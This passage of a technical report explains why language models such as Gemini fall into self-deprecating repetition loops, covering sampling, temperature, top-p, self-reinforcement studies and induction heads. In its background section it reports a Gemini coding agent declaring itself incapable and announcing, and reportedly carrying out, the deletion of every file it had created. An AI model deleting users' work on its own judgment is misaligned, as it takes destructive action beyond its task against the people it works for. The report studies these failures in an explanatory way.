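# Repetition loops as an explanation of language-model meltdown spirals

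## Background: how models generate text and what the meltdowns looked like

A language model generates text by computing which words are likely to follow the words it has been given. Chatbots and coding assistants such as Google's Gemini work this way. Occasionally, an assistant that is failing at a task produces a meltdown spiral, a stretch of output in which self-deprecation, panic or despair continues or grows while the task stalls. In this report, "distress language" means words that express frustration, shame, panic or despair, whether or not the model feels anything.

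According to the degeneration account, a meltdown spiral is an ordinary repetition loop whose wording happens to be emotional. Neural text generators have always been prone to such loops, which are a form of text degeneration, the collapse of generated text into repetition, empty patterns or incoherence. Whether this account is right depends on how models generate text.

### From scores to words

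Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes each step of generation. The model takes in its context, which is all the tokens available to it so far (instructions, the user's request and whatever it has already written in reply). It then computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the context. This process, called autoregressive decoding, repeats until the model produces a special end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

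In this procedure, the model cannot change a token after writing it. If it writes "I am a failure", that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next.

The model connects each new token to earlier ones through attention. At each position, many small components called attention heads score the earlier tokens for relevance and blend in information from them in proportion to those scores. A word from several pages back can therefore affect which token the model generates next.

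The conversion from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. If token $i$ has score $u_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halve the temperature and the favourite rises to 87 percent; double it and the favourite drops to 51. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, in other words, and one above 1 flattens it. As $T$ approaches zero the top token takes everything, which gives greedy decoding: always take the most probable token.

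Searching for the most probable text can make a language model repeat itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large a passage about a herd of unicorns in the Andes and decoded with beam search, a method that tracks several continuations at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. The output came to the name of a Mexican university and repeated it over and over. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but that together come up often.

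Their solution was top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities and draws a token from the set. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $p$ is 0.5, so the decoder chooses between A and B. If a single token has a probability of $p$ or more, it is the only one in the set, and sampling becomes greedy decoding for that step, which matters for loops.

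Google's advice to developers has linked low temperature with loops. Google Cloud suggests a temperature of at least 0.1 if a model falls into "infinite generation", and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* warns that going below the default of 1.0 may cause looping in Gemini 3 models. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, and one other model, Google ignores any temperature or top-p value that a developer supplies.

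The scores come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Either stage could be a source of the language seen in meltdowns. Web text includes many examples of programmers cursing their code and themselves, and post-training shapes how an assistant talks about its own work in the first person.

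### Models that act

Most of the known meltdowns happened in coding sessions, where the model was working as an agent. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as editing a file or running a test, and receives the results. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, runs its actions and manages its history. In Hydari and Iqbal's description of the cycle, the model writes some output, the harness extracts an action and runs it, the result comes back as an observation, and the harness updates the state for the next round.

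The history grows with each round. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up its context window, the maximum number of tokens one model call can involve. So an agent that has failed the same test twenty times may have twenty error messages in its context, along with its own remarks on each.

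Repetition can therefore build up within one piece of output, token by token, or across many rounds through the history. It also comes in several forms. A verbatim loop repeats the same sequence of tokens, while a semantic loop repeats the same thought in different words. In an action loop, an agent repeats a step it has already taken and learns nothing new from it.

### The Gemini reports of 2025

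In June 2025 the engineer Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot on X of Gemini giving up on a programming problem. The message, which the blogger Cook reproduced in *Self-loathing AI*, opens "I quit. I am clearly not capable of solving this problem." It then calls the code and the test cursed and Gemini a fool, recommends finding a more competent assistant, and announces the deletion of every file Gemini had created. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reported that Gemini then deleted the files, although the quoted message only announces the deletion. The message reads like a resignation letter and contains no loops or repeated sentences.

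The better-known case came a month later. A Reddit user, Level-Impossible13, had left Gemini working on a compiler in the code editor Cursor and walked away from the computer. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log the user found on returning. Early on, Gemini described a long debugging session and wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about the next test. Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool". After more failures, it made over 20 further attempts with increasingly despondent comments, including "I am going to have a stroke". In its final report, Gemini predicted that it would have a complete mental breakdown and apologised for the trouble. It then listed things it was a disgrace to, each larger than the one before, and ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

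The sentence repeated 86 times is four words and a full stop, perhaps five tokens, so the loop ran to about 430 tokens. If the model had given each next token of the loop a probability of 95 percent and the decoder had sampled from the full distribution, the chance of producing all 430 in a row would have been about 3 in 10 billion. At 99 percent per token, it would still have been only a little over 1 percent. Either the model gave every token a probability very close to 100 percent, or the decoder was discarding the alternatives, as top-p sampling does once one token is likely enough. (Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a default $p$ of 0.95 for that later model; Google has not said what value applied in the July session.) By the end, the preceding text almost completely determined what came next. This reasoning does not apply to the twenty or so attempts before the loop, because their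 wording kept changing.

Other users had similar stories. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) mentions one who asked Gemini to merge some old files and got a response containing the words "useless", "idiot" and, again, "disgrace".

After the account AISafetyMemes shared some of these outputs on X, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied on 7 August 2025: "This is an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix!" He added that Gemini was not having that bad of a day. Google did not answer Business Insider's request for comment (*Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing*, 2025), but a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug "affects less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that the company had shipped updates addressing it in the month since the July example. Windows Central's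 *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes the statement.

Google did not name a cause or say whether the "bug" was in the model or in the software that serves it. It also did not say which versions of Gemini were affected or what the updates changed. The traffic figure, "less than 1 percent", is only an upper limit. If "this bug" meant infinite looping in general, the figure also covers loops in which Gemini expressed no distress, so it does not give a rate for meltdowns.

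Gemini certainly produced plainer loops. In June 2025 a user of Cursor's support forum started a thread titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeats itself forever*, and the forum's reply attributed the problem to the model, not to Cursor. That December, four months after Google's statement, another thread, *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), reported an agent stuck on "I'll submit. I'll write. I'll confirm. Done." So the summer's updates had not eliminated Gemini's loops, at least not in the newer model. In July 2026 Google still listed reduced "execution loop spiraling" among the improvements in Gemini 3.6 Flash, again without an explanation.

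### Four claims in one explanation

Kilpatrick's reply is about the shortest possible version of the degeneration account. Spelled out, the account makes four claims.

The persistence claim is that repetition dynamics keep a spiral going, because text already in the context makes more text of the same kind likely. The onset claim is that these dynamics also start the spiral, without a separate trigger such as a response to failure that the model learned in training. The content claim is that the emotional words are incidental, and neutral words in their place would have looped the same way. The remedy claim is that suppressing repetition ends the spiral, for example with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of already used tokens during decoding.

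Any of these claims can be false while another is true. For example, an agent that fails a test for the twentieth time might write "I am a fool" because its training text contains many programmers writing much the same at that point. One commenter quoted by Engadget guessed at something like this. Once the sentence is in the context, it may well lead the model to repeat it. The persistence claim would then be true and the onset claim false. Cook's own comment on the screenshots addresses persistence but not onset. He found it easy to imagine that a model that "starts digging a hole" won't stop, since these models work by predicting tokens.

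A third thread on the Cursor forum, *Funny Derailing of Gemini Pro for Lint Errors* (2025), shows how hard it is to tell from anecdotes what sets off a meltdown. A user reported that Gemini had derailed three times, and only when asked to fix lint errors, which are automatic warnings about the style and quality of code. The trigger could be the task itself, or it could be the repetitive text, since lists of lint errors tend to be full of near-identical lines that might set off a repetition loop. Another complication is that, according to one participant, Gemini had fixed the errors before the rant began, so a meltdown may not require a failed task.

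The content claim, that the wording is incidental, could be false even if repetition both starts and sustains the spiral. GPT-2's repeated university name and the "I'll submit" loop show that a loop doesn't need emotional words, but not that emotional words make no difference. A model that has written "I have no more ideas" may be less likely to return to the task than one that has written "I'll submit", because another idea is an unlikely continuation of the first phrase. Distress language would then help sustain the loop.

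The remedy claim is the most practical of the four, but it does not follow from persistence. If the sampler penalises the tokens of "I am a disgrace", the model may move on to "failure", then "embarrassment", then "fool", which ends the verbatim loop but not the semantic one. A successful remedy would not confirm the rest of the account either, because a harness that cuts off the output at the third identical line would have stopped the July session 83 repetitions early, whatever had set it off.

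## Why a repeated sentence becomes more likely each time

The persistence claim rests on self-reinforcement, an effect that is easy to measure. When a text already contains the same sentence several times in a row, a language model will usually give that sentence a higher probability of coming next than it did before the repeats. Another copy raises the probability again. Self-reinforcement is the best-supported part of the degeneration account.

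Self-reinforcement has an exact definition. Take a sentence of $L$ tokens that stands $n$ times in a row in the context. Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $l$ of the next copy, provided that the copy has matched so far. Self-reinforcement means that $p_{n,l}$ rises as $n$ grows. If the decoder samples from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the chance of getting the whole next copy is the product

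$$Q_n = p_{n,1} \times p_{n,2} \times \dots \times p_{n,L}$$

The definition concerns the change in a sentence's probability, regardless of how high that probability is. A sentence whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has strongly reinforced itself, but the model is still very unlikely to repeat it.

### Early explanations

Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large for each decoding method, and called a passage repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. Greedy decoding produced repetitive passages 74 percent of the time and beam search 29 percent. Sampling from the full distribution did so only 0.2 percent of the time, about as often as human writers. They also found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated, which they called a positive feedback loop. This happened with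 the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones.

They attributed the gap between human and machine text to people's habit of not stating the obvious. People therefore keep choosing words other than the most predictable one, and a decoder that always seeks the most predictable word produces text nobody would write. This explains bland output, but it doesn't obviously explain why a sentence's probability should rise with every copy.

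In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute repetition to how models are trained. In pretraining, a model only continues human text, so it is never trained to continue its own output, and nothing corrects the errors that build up when it does. In the greedy output of a model that Welleck and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles, 44 percent of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6 percent in the human text. The model was biased towards repetition even when given only human text. Its top prediction for the next word was one of the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the true next word was one of them 49 percent of the time.

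Their remedy added a penalty to training, the unlikelihood loss:

$$-\sum_{c} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $c$ runs over words the model should not produce next, such as those that already appear in the context and are not the correct next word. The loss grows as the model gives these words more probability. Welleck and colleagues also applied this loss to the model's own output, wherever that output had begun to repeat. After both kinds of training, the share of duplicates in greedy output fell from 44 to 6 percent.

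One of their examples looks oddly like a meltdown. The model received a passage about an aircraft with failing engines, whose pilot announces that they are going in. It continued with "We're going to crash" and repeated that sentence until the output ended. The model dated from 2019, was trained only on Wikipedia, and had no post-training to make it sound like an assistant. The example is a small precedent for the degeneration account because repetition sustained the alarm, although the passage had already given the model a crash to write about.

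Training may not be able to remove the effect entirely, because copying from context is often correct. If ten rows of a table have ended in "passed", the eleventh probably will too. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes how any two tokens that repeatedly occur together in a context form a strong connection, and calls this an inevitable result of maximising likelihood. These connections help a model learn patterns from examples in its prompt, but sometimes lead it to learn spurious ones.

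### Repeating sentences by hand

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied Holtzman's observation in a controlled experiment. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and measured the probability that the model gave to each token of each copy. Models don't always loop when researchers want them to, and when they do, stray symbols and small changes of wording make the copies hard to compare. Pasting identical copies avoids both problems. It also lets researchers test whether the effect applies to any sentence or only to those that a model happens to get stuck on.

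Xu and colleagues illustrate this with "I love oranges. I love oranges." The first time the model reaches "I love", many words could follow. The second time, the context already contains "I love oranges", so the model can copy "oranges". The researchers compared the probability of "oranges" in the two sentences, then did the same for the third copy, the fourth and so on.

They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and tested it on 1,000 sentences from other Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. For each copy of a sentence, they calculated three measures. The average token probability is the mean probability of the copy's tokens. The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original sentence. The winner rate is the share that are both more probable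 than before and the most probable option at their position. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable token, so once every token in a sentence is a winner, it will write the whole sentence again.

A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens in all three collections. As the copies accumulated, all three measures kept rising and then levelled off. This happened with the random strings too, so a sentence doesn't need to be grammatical, meaningful or sad to reinforce itself. That gives some support to the content claim, at least for persistence.

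But the strength of the effect depended on how probable the sentence was to begin with. Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by the initial probability of their tokens, and the groups that started higher also ended higher. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, especially under greedy decoding, so its own sentences are among the most prone to repeat. In a meltdown spiral, if twenty failed attempts make "I am a disgrace" likely, they could also make it strongly self-reinforcing. Distress language could then affect the loop through its probability, whatever role its meaning plays.

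Xu and colleagues also found the effect in loops that a model falls into on its own. When their model got stuck repeating a sentence about the location of a lunar crater, the probability of the word "located" rose with almost every copy. They did not establish what property of the network, or of language, makes the probability rise.

### Training the effect away

Their fix, DITTO, uses the same trick of pasting a sentence repeatedly, but this time during training. The model sees a text that consists of one sentence over and over, and learns to make each copy less probable than the one before. The loss for a token is

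$$-\log\bigl(1 - \lvert p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l} \rvert\bigr)$$

where $p_{n-1,l}$ is the probability of the same token in the previous copy. The loss is smallest when the new probability is exactly $\lambda$ times the old one. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the value used for open-ended writing, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next, then 0.2, then 0.1. Half of the training remained ordinary text, to preserve useful repetition such as names.

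In the model trained with DITTO, the probability of a repeated sentence dropped quickly as copies accumulated, instead of rising. The share of duplicate sentences in greedy output fell from 14.5 percent to 2.9 percent, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the stronger version of unlikelihood training left only 0.05 percent duplicate sentences in greedy output, far fewer than DITTO did. Yet when they pasted repeated sentences into the context of models trained with unlikelihood, the probability of those sentences still climbed with each repetition. So a model that rarely loops in everyday use can still be prone to continue a loop once one exists.

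The length of the training examples also affects how long a run of repetition a fix can handle. When Xu and colleagues built DITTO training examples by repeating sentences only up to 150 tokens, the model resisted repetition in short runs, but in longer runs the probability of repeating gradually rose again. A coding agent's history can be hundreds of times longer than 150 tokens.

### Current models

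These results come from a small model of an old type, but newer models have the same problem. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the pasting experiment with up to 200 copies on eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The typical token's probability was already above 95 percent after one repetition. Its odds kept rising, steeply for a few more copies and then, in most models, slowly. After 200 copies, its probability was about 99.75 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the weakest effect, and less than two parts in a hundred million short of certainty in Gemma-2-9B, the model with the strongest.

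Even if a typical token is very likely to be repeated, the model can leave the loop at a single uncertain one. The first word after a full stop is an obvious candidate, since almost anything can begin a sentence. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 copies before every token in half of the sentences had a probability of at least 90 percent.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same levelling-off in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, a study of pruned models, which have had parts of their network deleted to make them smaller and faster. When they repeated a sentence about a peaceful cemetery after an ordinary opening, the probabilities of its tokens quickly settled close to their maximum. They then took 1,000 pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences and repeated the second sentence ten times. In a pruned Llama model with standard retraining, the average probability of continuing the repetition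 again rose fast and flattened out.

The ordinary opening matters because, when a context contains only copies of one sentence, another copy is arguably the correct prediction. A real session also contains instructions, code and error messages that the model can continue from. Lee and colleagues used short openings, so the pasting experiments probably still overstate how soon a sentence would take over in an agent's history. They are a better guide to the later part of a loop, when copies fill the recent context in a real session too.

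### How long a loop lasts

Small differences in token probability greatly affect whether a loop continues. Suppose a sentence has five tokens, like the one in the July loop. If each token has a probability of 0.6, the chance that the sentence recurs is $0.6^5$, or about 0.08. At 0.99 per token, it is about 0.95.

If the chance of another copy stayed constant at $q$, the expected number of further copies would be

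$$q + q^2 + q^3 + \dots = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

since a second copy requires two successes, a third requires three, and so on. At a $q$ of 0.95 that comes to about 19. An expectation of 86 copies, as in July, needs a $q$ of about 0.989, which is 0.998 per token.

This estimate is rough because it comes from a single loop, and loop lengths vary widely around their average. A run of 86 would be unremarkable for any $q$ between about 0.966 and 0.9994. Even a $q$ of 0.966 requires a probability above 0.99 per token, as long as the decoder was sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.

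In reality $q$ isn't constant, because each copy raises it. The table below follows a five-token sentence with invented but plausible probabilities.

| Next copy | Probability per token | Chance of this copy | Chance of getting this far | Expected further copies if $q$ stayed here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st repeat | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.078 | 0.1 |
| 2nd | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.015 | 1.4 |
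| 4th | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| 5th | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 9.4 |
| 6th | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 19 |
| 7th and later | 0.998 | 0.99 | – | 99 |

Only one sentence in a hundred is repeated six times, and most of the others are never repeated at all. Those that reach six repeats are then repeated about a hundred more times on average. Self-reinforcement therefore predicts that loops are rare but very long. That fits the July session, where the prediction was that the report's last line would appear either once or many times, and it appeared 86 times.

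Chen and Wang measured real values for the bottom row. After 200 copies, the typical chance of leaving the loop during one copy ranged from 1 in 10 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3-8B. If those chances stayed constant, the loop would run for another 9 copies on average in Llama-3.2-3B and about another 6,300 in Qwen3-8B.

Top-p sampling makes it impossible to leave the loop at any token whose probability has reached $p$, because it discards every other token. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. They tested their pasted sentences and a few other texts with $p$ set to 0.9. Depending on the model, between 71 and 100 percent of these texts stayed locked at every token through the last ten copies measured, while none did without truncation.

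A loop cannot end by itself if the model can only repeat itself at every token. So in July, either a length limit cut the output off after the 86th copy, or the model could still have produced a different token at one or more points, perhaps right after the full stop.

### What temperature can and cannot do

Since greedy decoding loops so much more than sampling, temperature looks like the natural control. How much it helps depends on how far the loop has got, and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show why. One token continues the loop and the other leaves it. If the first has a score that is higher by $g$, the softmax gives it a probability of

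$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

At the start of a loop, the gap $g$ is small. A token probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1 corresponds to a $g$ of 0.405. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.69, and the chance of repeating a whole five-token sentence doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. At a temperature of 0.1 that chance is 0.92, so a sentence that would probably have appeared only once is very likely to repeat, and each repetition makes the next more likely.

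The gap is large deep inside a loop. Chen and Wang's typical tokens ended up with log-odds between 6 and 18. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, the log-odds at a temperature of 1 equal $g$. The next table shows the chance of one more copy of the five-token sentence and, in brackets, the chance of 86 more in a row.

| Stage | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance ($g$ = 0.405) | 0.16 (practically 0) | 0.08 (practically 0) | 0.05 (practically 0) |
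| Established loop ($g$ = 6.2) | 0.99998 (0.998) | 0.990 (0.42) | 0.80 (practically 0) |
| Saturated loop ($g$ = 12) | practically 1 (practically 1) | 0.99997 (0.997) | 0.988 (0.34) |

In the saturated loop, any temperature between 0.5 and 1 gives practically the same result. Even a temperature of 2, which is high enough to ruin most text, leaves a one-in-three chance of 86 more copies. Doubling the temperature ends the established loop in the middle row within a few copies, even though its tokens have a probability of 0.998. Temperature stops having much effect only when the probabilities are much closer to 1 than that.

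Real models behave much like the two-token version. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured escapes from loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that the chance of leaving at each token follows $e^{-g/T}$. The gap $g$ widens as the loop goes on and then saturates. Each token is another chance to leave, so without truncation, a long enough output will escape at any fixed temperature. Over $N$ tokens, one escape becomes likely at a temperature of about $g/\ln N$. For a gap of 12, that is 2.0 over the 430 tokens of the July loop and 1.5 over 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, escape becomes likely only after more than 100,000 tokens, longer than most users would wait.

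The two-token version leaves out the long tail of other tokens, which gains probability as the temperature rises. Escaping a loop at high temperatures is therefore easier than the table implies, but often leads to nonsense. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports on a decoder that always keeps the two most probable tokens available, which allows escapes while excluding the long tail. At a temperature of 1, keeping the second token had almost no effect, because a token with a probability of one in a million is almost never picked. At a temperature of 2, under one truncation rule, it reduced the share of outputs with loops from 75 percent to 2 percent.

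So a normal temperature helps mostly early on. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition in GPT-2 rose sharply once the temperature went below 0.9. Chen and Wang had two models write tables, logs and similar structured text without truncation, 360 times each. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit 53 times and Llama-3.1-8B 40 times. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3-4B did so 24 times and Llama-3.1-8B never did.

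### Getting into the loop

Lee and colleagues make the distinction between entering a loop and staying in it explicit. They bound the chance that a loop dominates a text by

$$R \times \rho^{\,\ell}$$

where $R$ is the chance of entering a loop at all, $\rho$ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more token, and $\ell$ is the number of tokens it must last to count. Halving $R$ halves the bound. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.95 does far more: for a loop of 60 tokens, it cuts the bound from 0.55 of $R$ to 0.05 of $R$.

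They also tested how easily a loop can be averted as it begins. They generated 1,000 continuations with an unpruned Llama model, found the ones that had fallen into loops, and went back to the point where the repeated phrase first began to recur. They replaced two tokens there, choosing from the model's top two candidates, and let it continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of looping texts fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent. Greedy decoding has no randomness, so the replaced tokens must have caused that drop. With top-p sampling the share fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent, although some of that drop may come simply from drawing new random tokens. Most loops could therefore have been avoided at the start, but about two in five of the greedy ones formed anyway.

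Pruning made loops more common, raising the rate under sampling from 5.9 percent to between 12 and 15 percent. Lee and colleagues designed two training methods to lower it. Both adjust the pruned model while it learns to imitate the original. FOCUS gives more weight to tokens the original is confident about, so that less probability leaks to tokens the original rates as unlikely. RePAIR takes a text in which the pruned model looped, has the original model continue from just before the loop, and trains the pruned model to favour that continuation. In a test on a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, imitation alone left 7.3 percent of texts looping, and adding DITTO reduced this to 5.3 percent. FOCUS and RePAIR together reduced it to 0.6 percent, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. FOCUS also slowed the rise in probability when the researchers pasted in repeated sentences, so it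 affected whether loops continue as well as whether they start.

Whether a model starts to loop depends heavily on what it is writing. In Chen and Wang's tests at the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21 percent of its structured outputs and none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16 percent and 7 percent. Size seems to matter too, and larger models may start looping less often but stay in loops longer. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped less than a third as often as the 4-billion one on the same prompts, while Farid found that larger models need a higher temperature to get out of the same kind of loop. If both patterns hold for the largest commercial models, their loops should be uncommon but hard to escape. However, this is a guess, because Farid's models were much older and smaller than Chen and Wang's.

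Repetition can also help start a loop. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that listen and talk at the same time and sometimes get stuck on a word such as "yeah" or "okay". In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate was becoming more frequent before the loop began. The researchers also inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. The PersonaPlex finding is the best evidence here that repetition helps start loops, because the loop grew out of milder repetition with no outside trigger at the moment it began.

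This evidence still concerns words that were already in the conversation. Xu and colleagues and Chen and Wang pasted in the repeated sentences, and Lee and colleagues intervened only once a phrase had started to recur. These experiments explain very well why Gemini kept writing "I am a disgrace" after it had done so a few times, but not why it wrote the sentence in the first place. In July the comments had been getting gloomier for about twenty attempts before the long verbatim loop, and the June resignation letter contained no repeated sentence. A self-reinforcing sentence cannot have produced either the gloomier comments or the letter, although single gloomy words may have made one another more likely, much as "purple" did.

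## Induction heads and other circuits that copy earlier text

The pasting experiments showed that a repeated sentence becomes more probable with each copy, but did not identify which parts of a network cause this. The best-understood candidate is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

### How an induction head works

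*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Here, each word and the full stop counts as one token. Copying the next word, "sat", takes two attention heads in different layers of the network.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before.
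2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with those records. The record at "sat" matches.
3. The induction head attends to that position and raises the score of the token there, so "sat" becomes more likely to come next.

If the decoder picks "sat", the same steps promote "on", then "the", and so on up to the full stop. The first full stop was followed by "The", so at the second one the circuit can promote "The" again. Every token in the sentence, including the last, now has a successor to copy, so the copying can loop.

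Induction heads apply the same rule whatever the tokens are, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by running models on random tokens repeated in the same order, where only copying can improve predictions. Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had developed induction heads.

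Those heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. By the end of that window, the probability they gave the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed this sudden improvement only when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching.

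Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from small models and found that almost all in-context learning in the attention-only models depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared together. Later work has weakened their broader hypothesis that induction heads also account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on a different type of head, which encodes what the task is. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

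The case for these circuits is stronger for literal copying, which is a narrower skill. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model called HAPAX, whose training skipped every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly, so the model gained nothing from learning to copy. HAPAX was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinarily trained model at continuing repeated random sequences. It also did worse on nearly all tasks that require picking an answer out of the prompt, which shows why ordinary training produces copying circuits.

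### Why more copies mean more copying

An induction head could also account for self-reinforcement, because attention is a softmax over earlier positions and each copy adds another position that matches. Suppose that a matching position gets 50 times the weight of any other, and that the context holds 500 unrelated tokens. Each copy of a five-token sentence adds one match and four other tokens, so after $n$ copies the share of attention on matching positions is

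$$\frac{50n}{50n + 4n + 500}$$

This comes to 9 percent after one copy, 48 percent after ten and 84 percent after 86. It can never exceed 93 percent. The numbers are invented, but the curve has the same shape as in the pasting experiments, a steep rise followed by a plateau.

Real induction heads don't all behave like this. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and looked at the induction heads in one layer of a small Qwen model. One head attended about equally to all the repetitions, as the formula assumes, while another attended mostly to the latest. The second kind of head gains little from additional copies, so the rise must come from other heads or later layers.

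### Two routes into the same loop

If copying alone caused loops, a loop should look the same inside the network however it started. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this prediction on Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They cut each of 16,000 human-written sentences to its first 50 characters and had the 1.4-billion-parameter model continue it by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. The output fell into a loop in 82 percent of cases. On a smaller sample, the rates were 99 percent for the smallest model and 83 percent for the largest.

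The researchers then created an induced version of each of these natural loops by writing the looping phrase twice, with nothing before it, and having the model continue. Every such prompt produced a loop. The model therefore produced identical output in both conditions, although the context was ordinary prose in one and only the repeated phrase in the other.

In natural loops, the looping tokens had high probability from the first cycle, while in induced loops their probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle, after which the two conditions converged. The design explains part of the initial gap, because greedy decoding had chosen each token in the natural phrases as the most probable one in its original context, and the induced prompts removed that context. Still, the high first-cycle probability in natural loops means that a phrase can be highly probable before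 the model has repeated it.

To see which heads were involved, Mahaut and Franzon translated each attention head's output into scores for vocabulary tokens, then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely token that would break it. Two heads scored the continuing token higher in both natural and induced loops. In natural loops, these heads contributed little at first, but their contribution jumped to its maximum at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. The researchers suggest that something else produces the first repetitions, which then trigger the copying seen in induced loops.

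Other heads were specific to one condition. One in the eighth layer pushed strongly towards continuing natural loops and against continuing induced ones, while one in the tenth was active only in induced loops. In natural loops, nearly all heads pushed slightly towards repetition and none pushed noticeably against it. In induced loops, most heads were close to neutral, and a few pushed against repetition more and more strongly as the cycles went on, but not enough to end the loop.

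Induced and natural loops also differed under top-p sampling. After several copies, induced loops mostly continued with the same words even when $p$ was high. Natural loops were more likely to change their wording, though the output often still repeated something.

Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off, so their results show which heads favoured the loop but don't establish whether the loop needed them. The models are also small by current standards and had no post-training. But a handover between mechanisms at about the second cycle would fit the July session. One mechanism would have produced the varied comments, and another would have been mainly responsible for the verbatim loop.

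The two kinds of repetition may also develop at different times. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), the copying kind depends on a specialised circuit that forms late in training, while the natural kind appears very early and has no dedicated circuit. In the natural kind, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model falls back on repeating itself.

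### Repetition neurons and features

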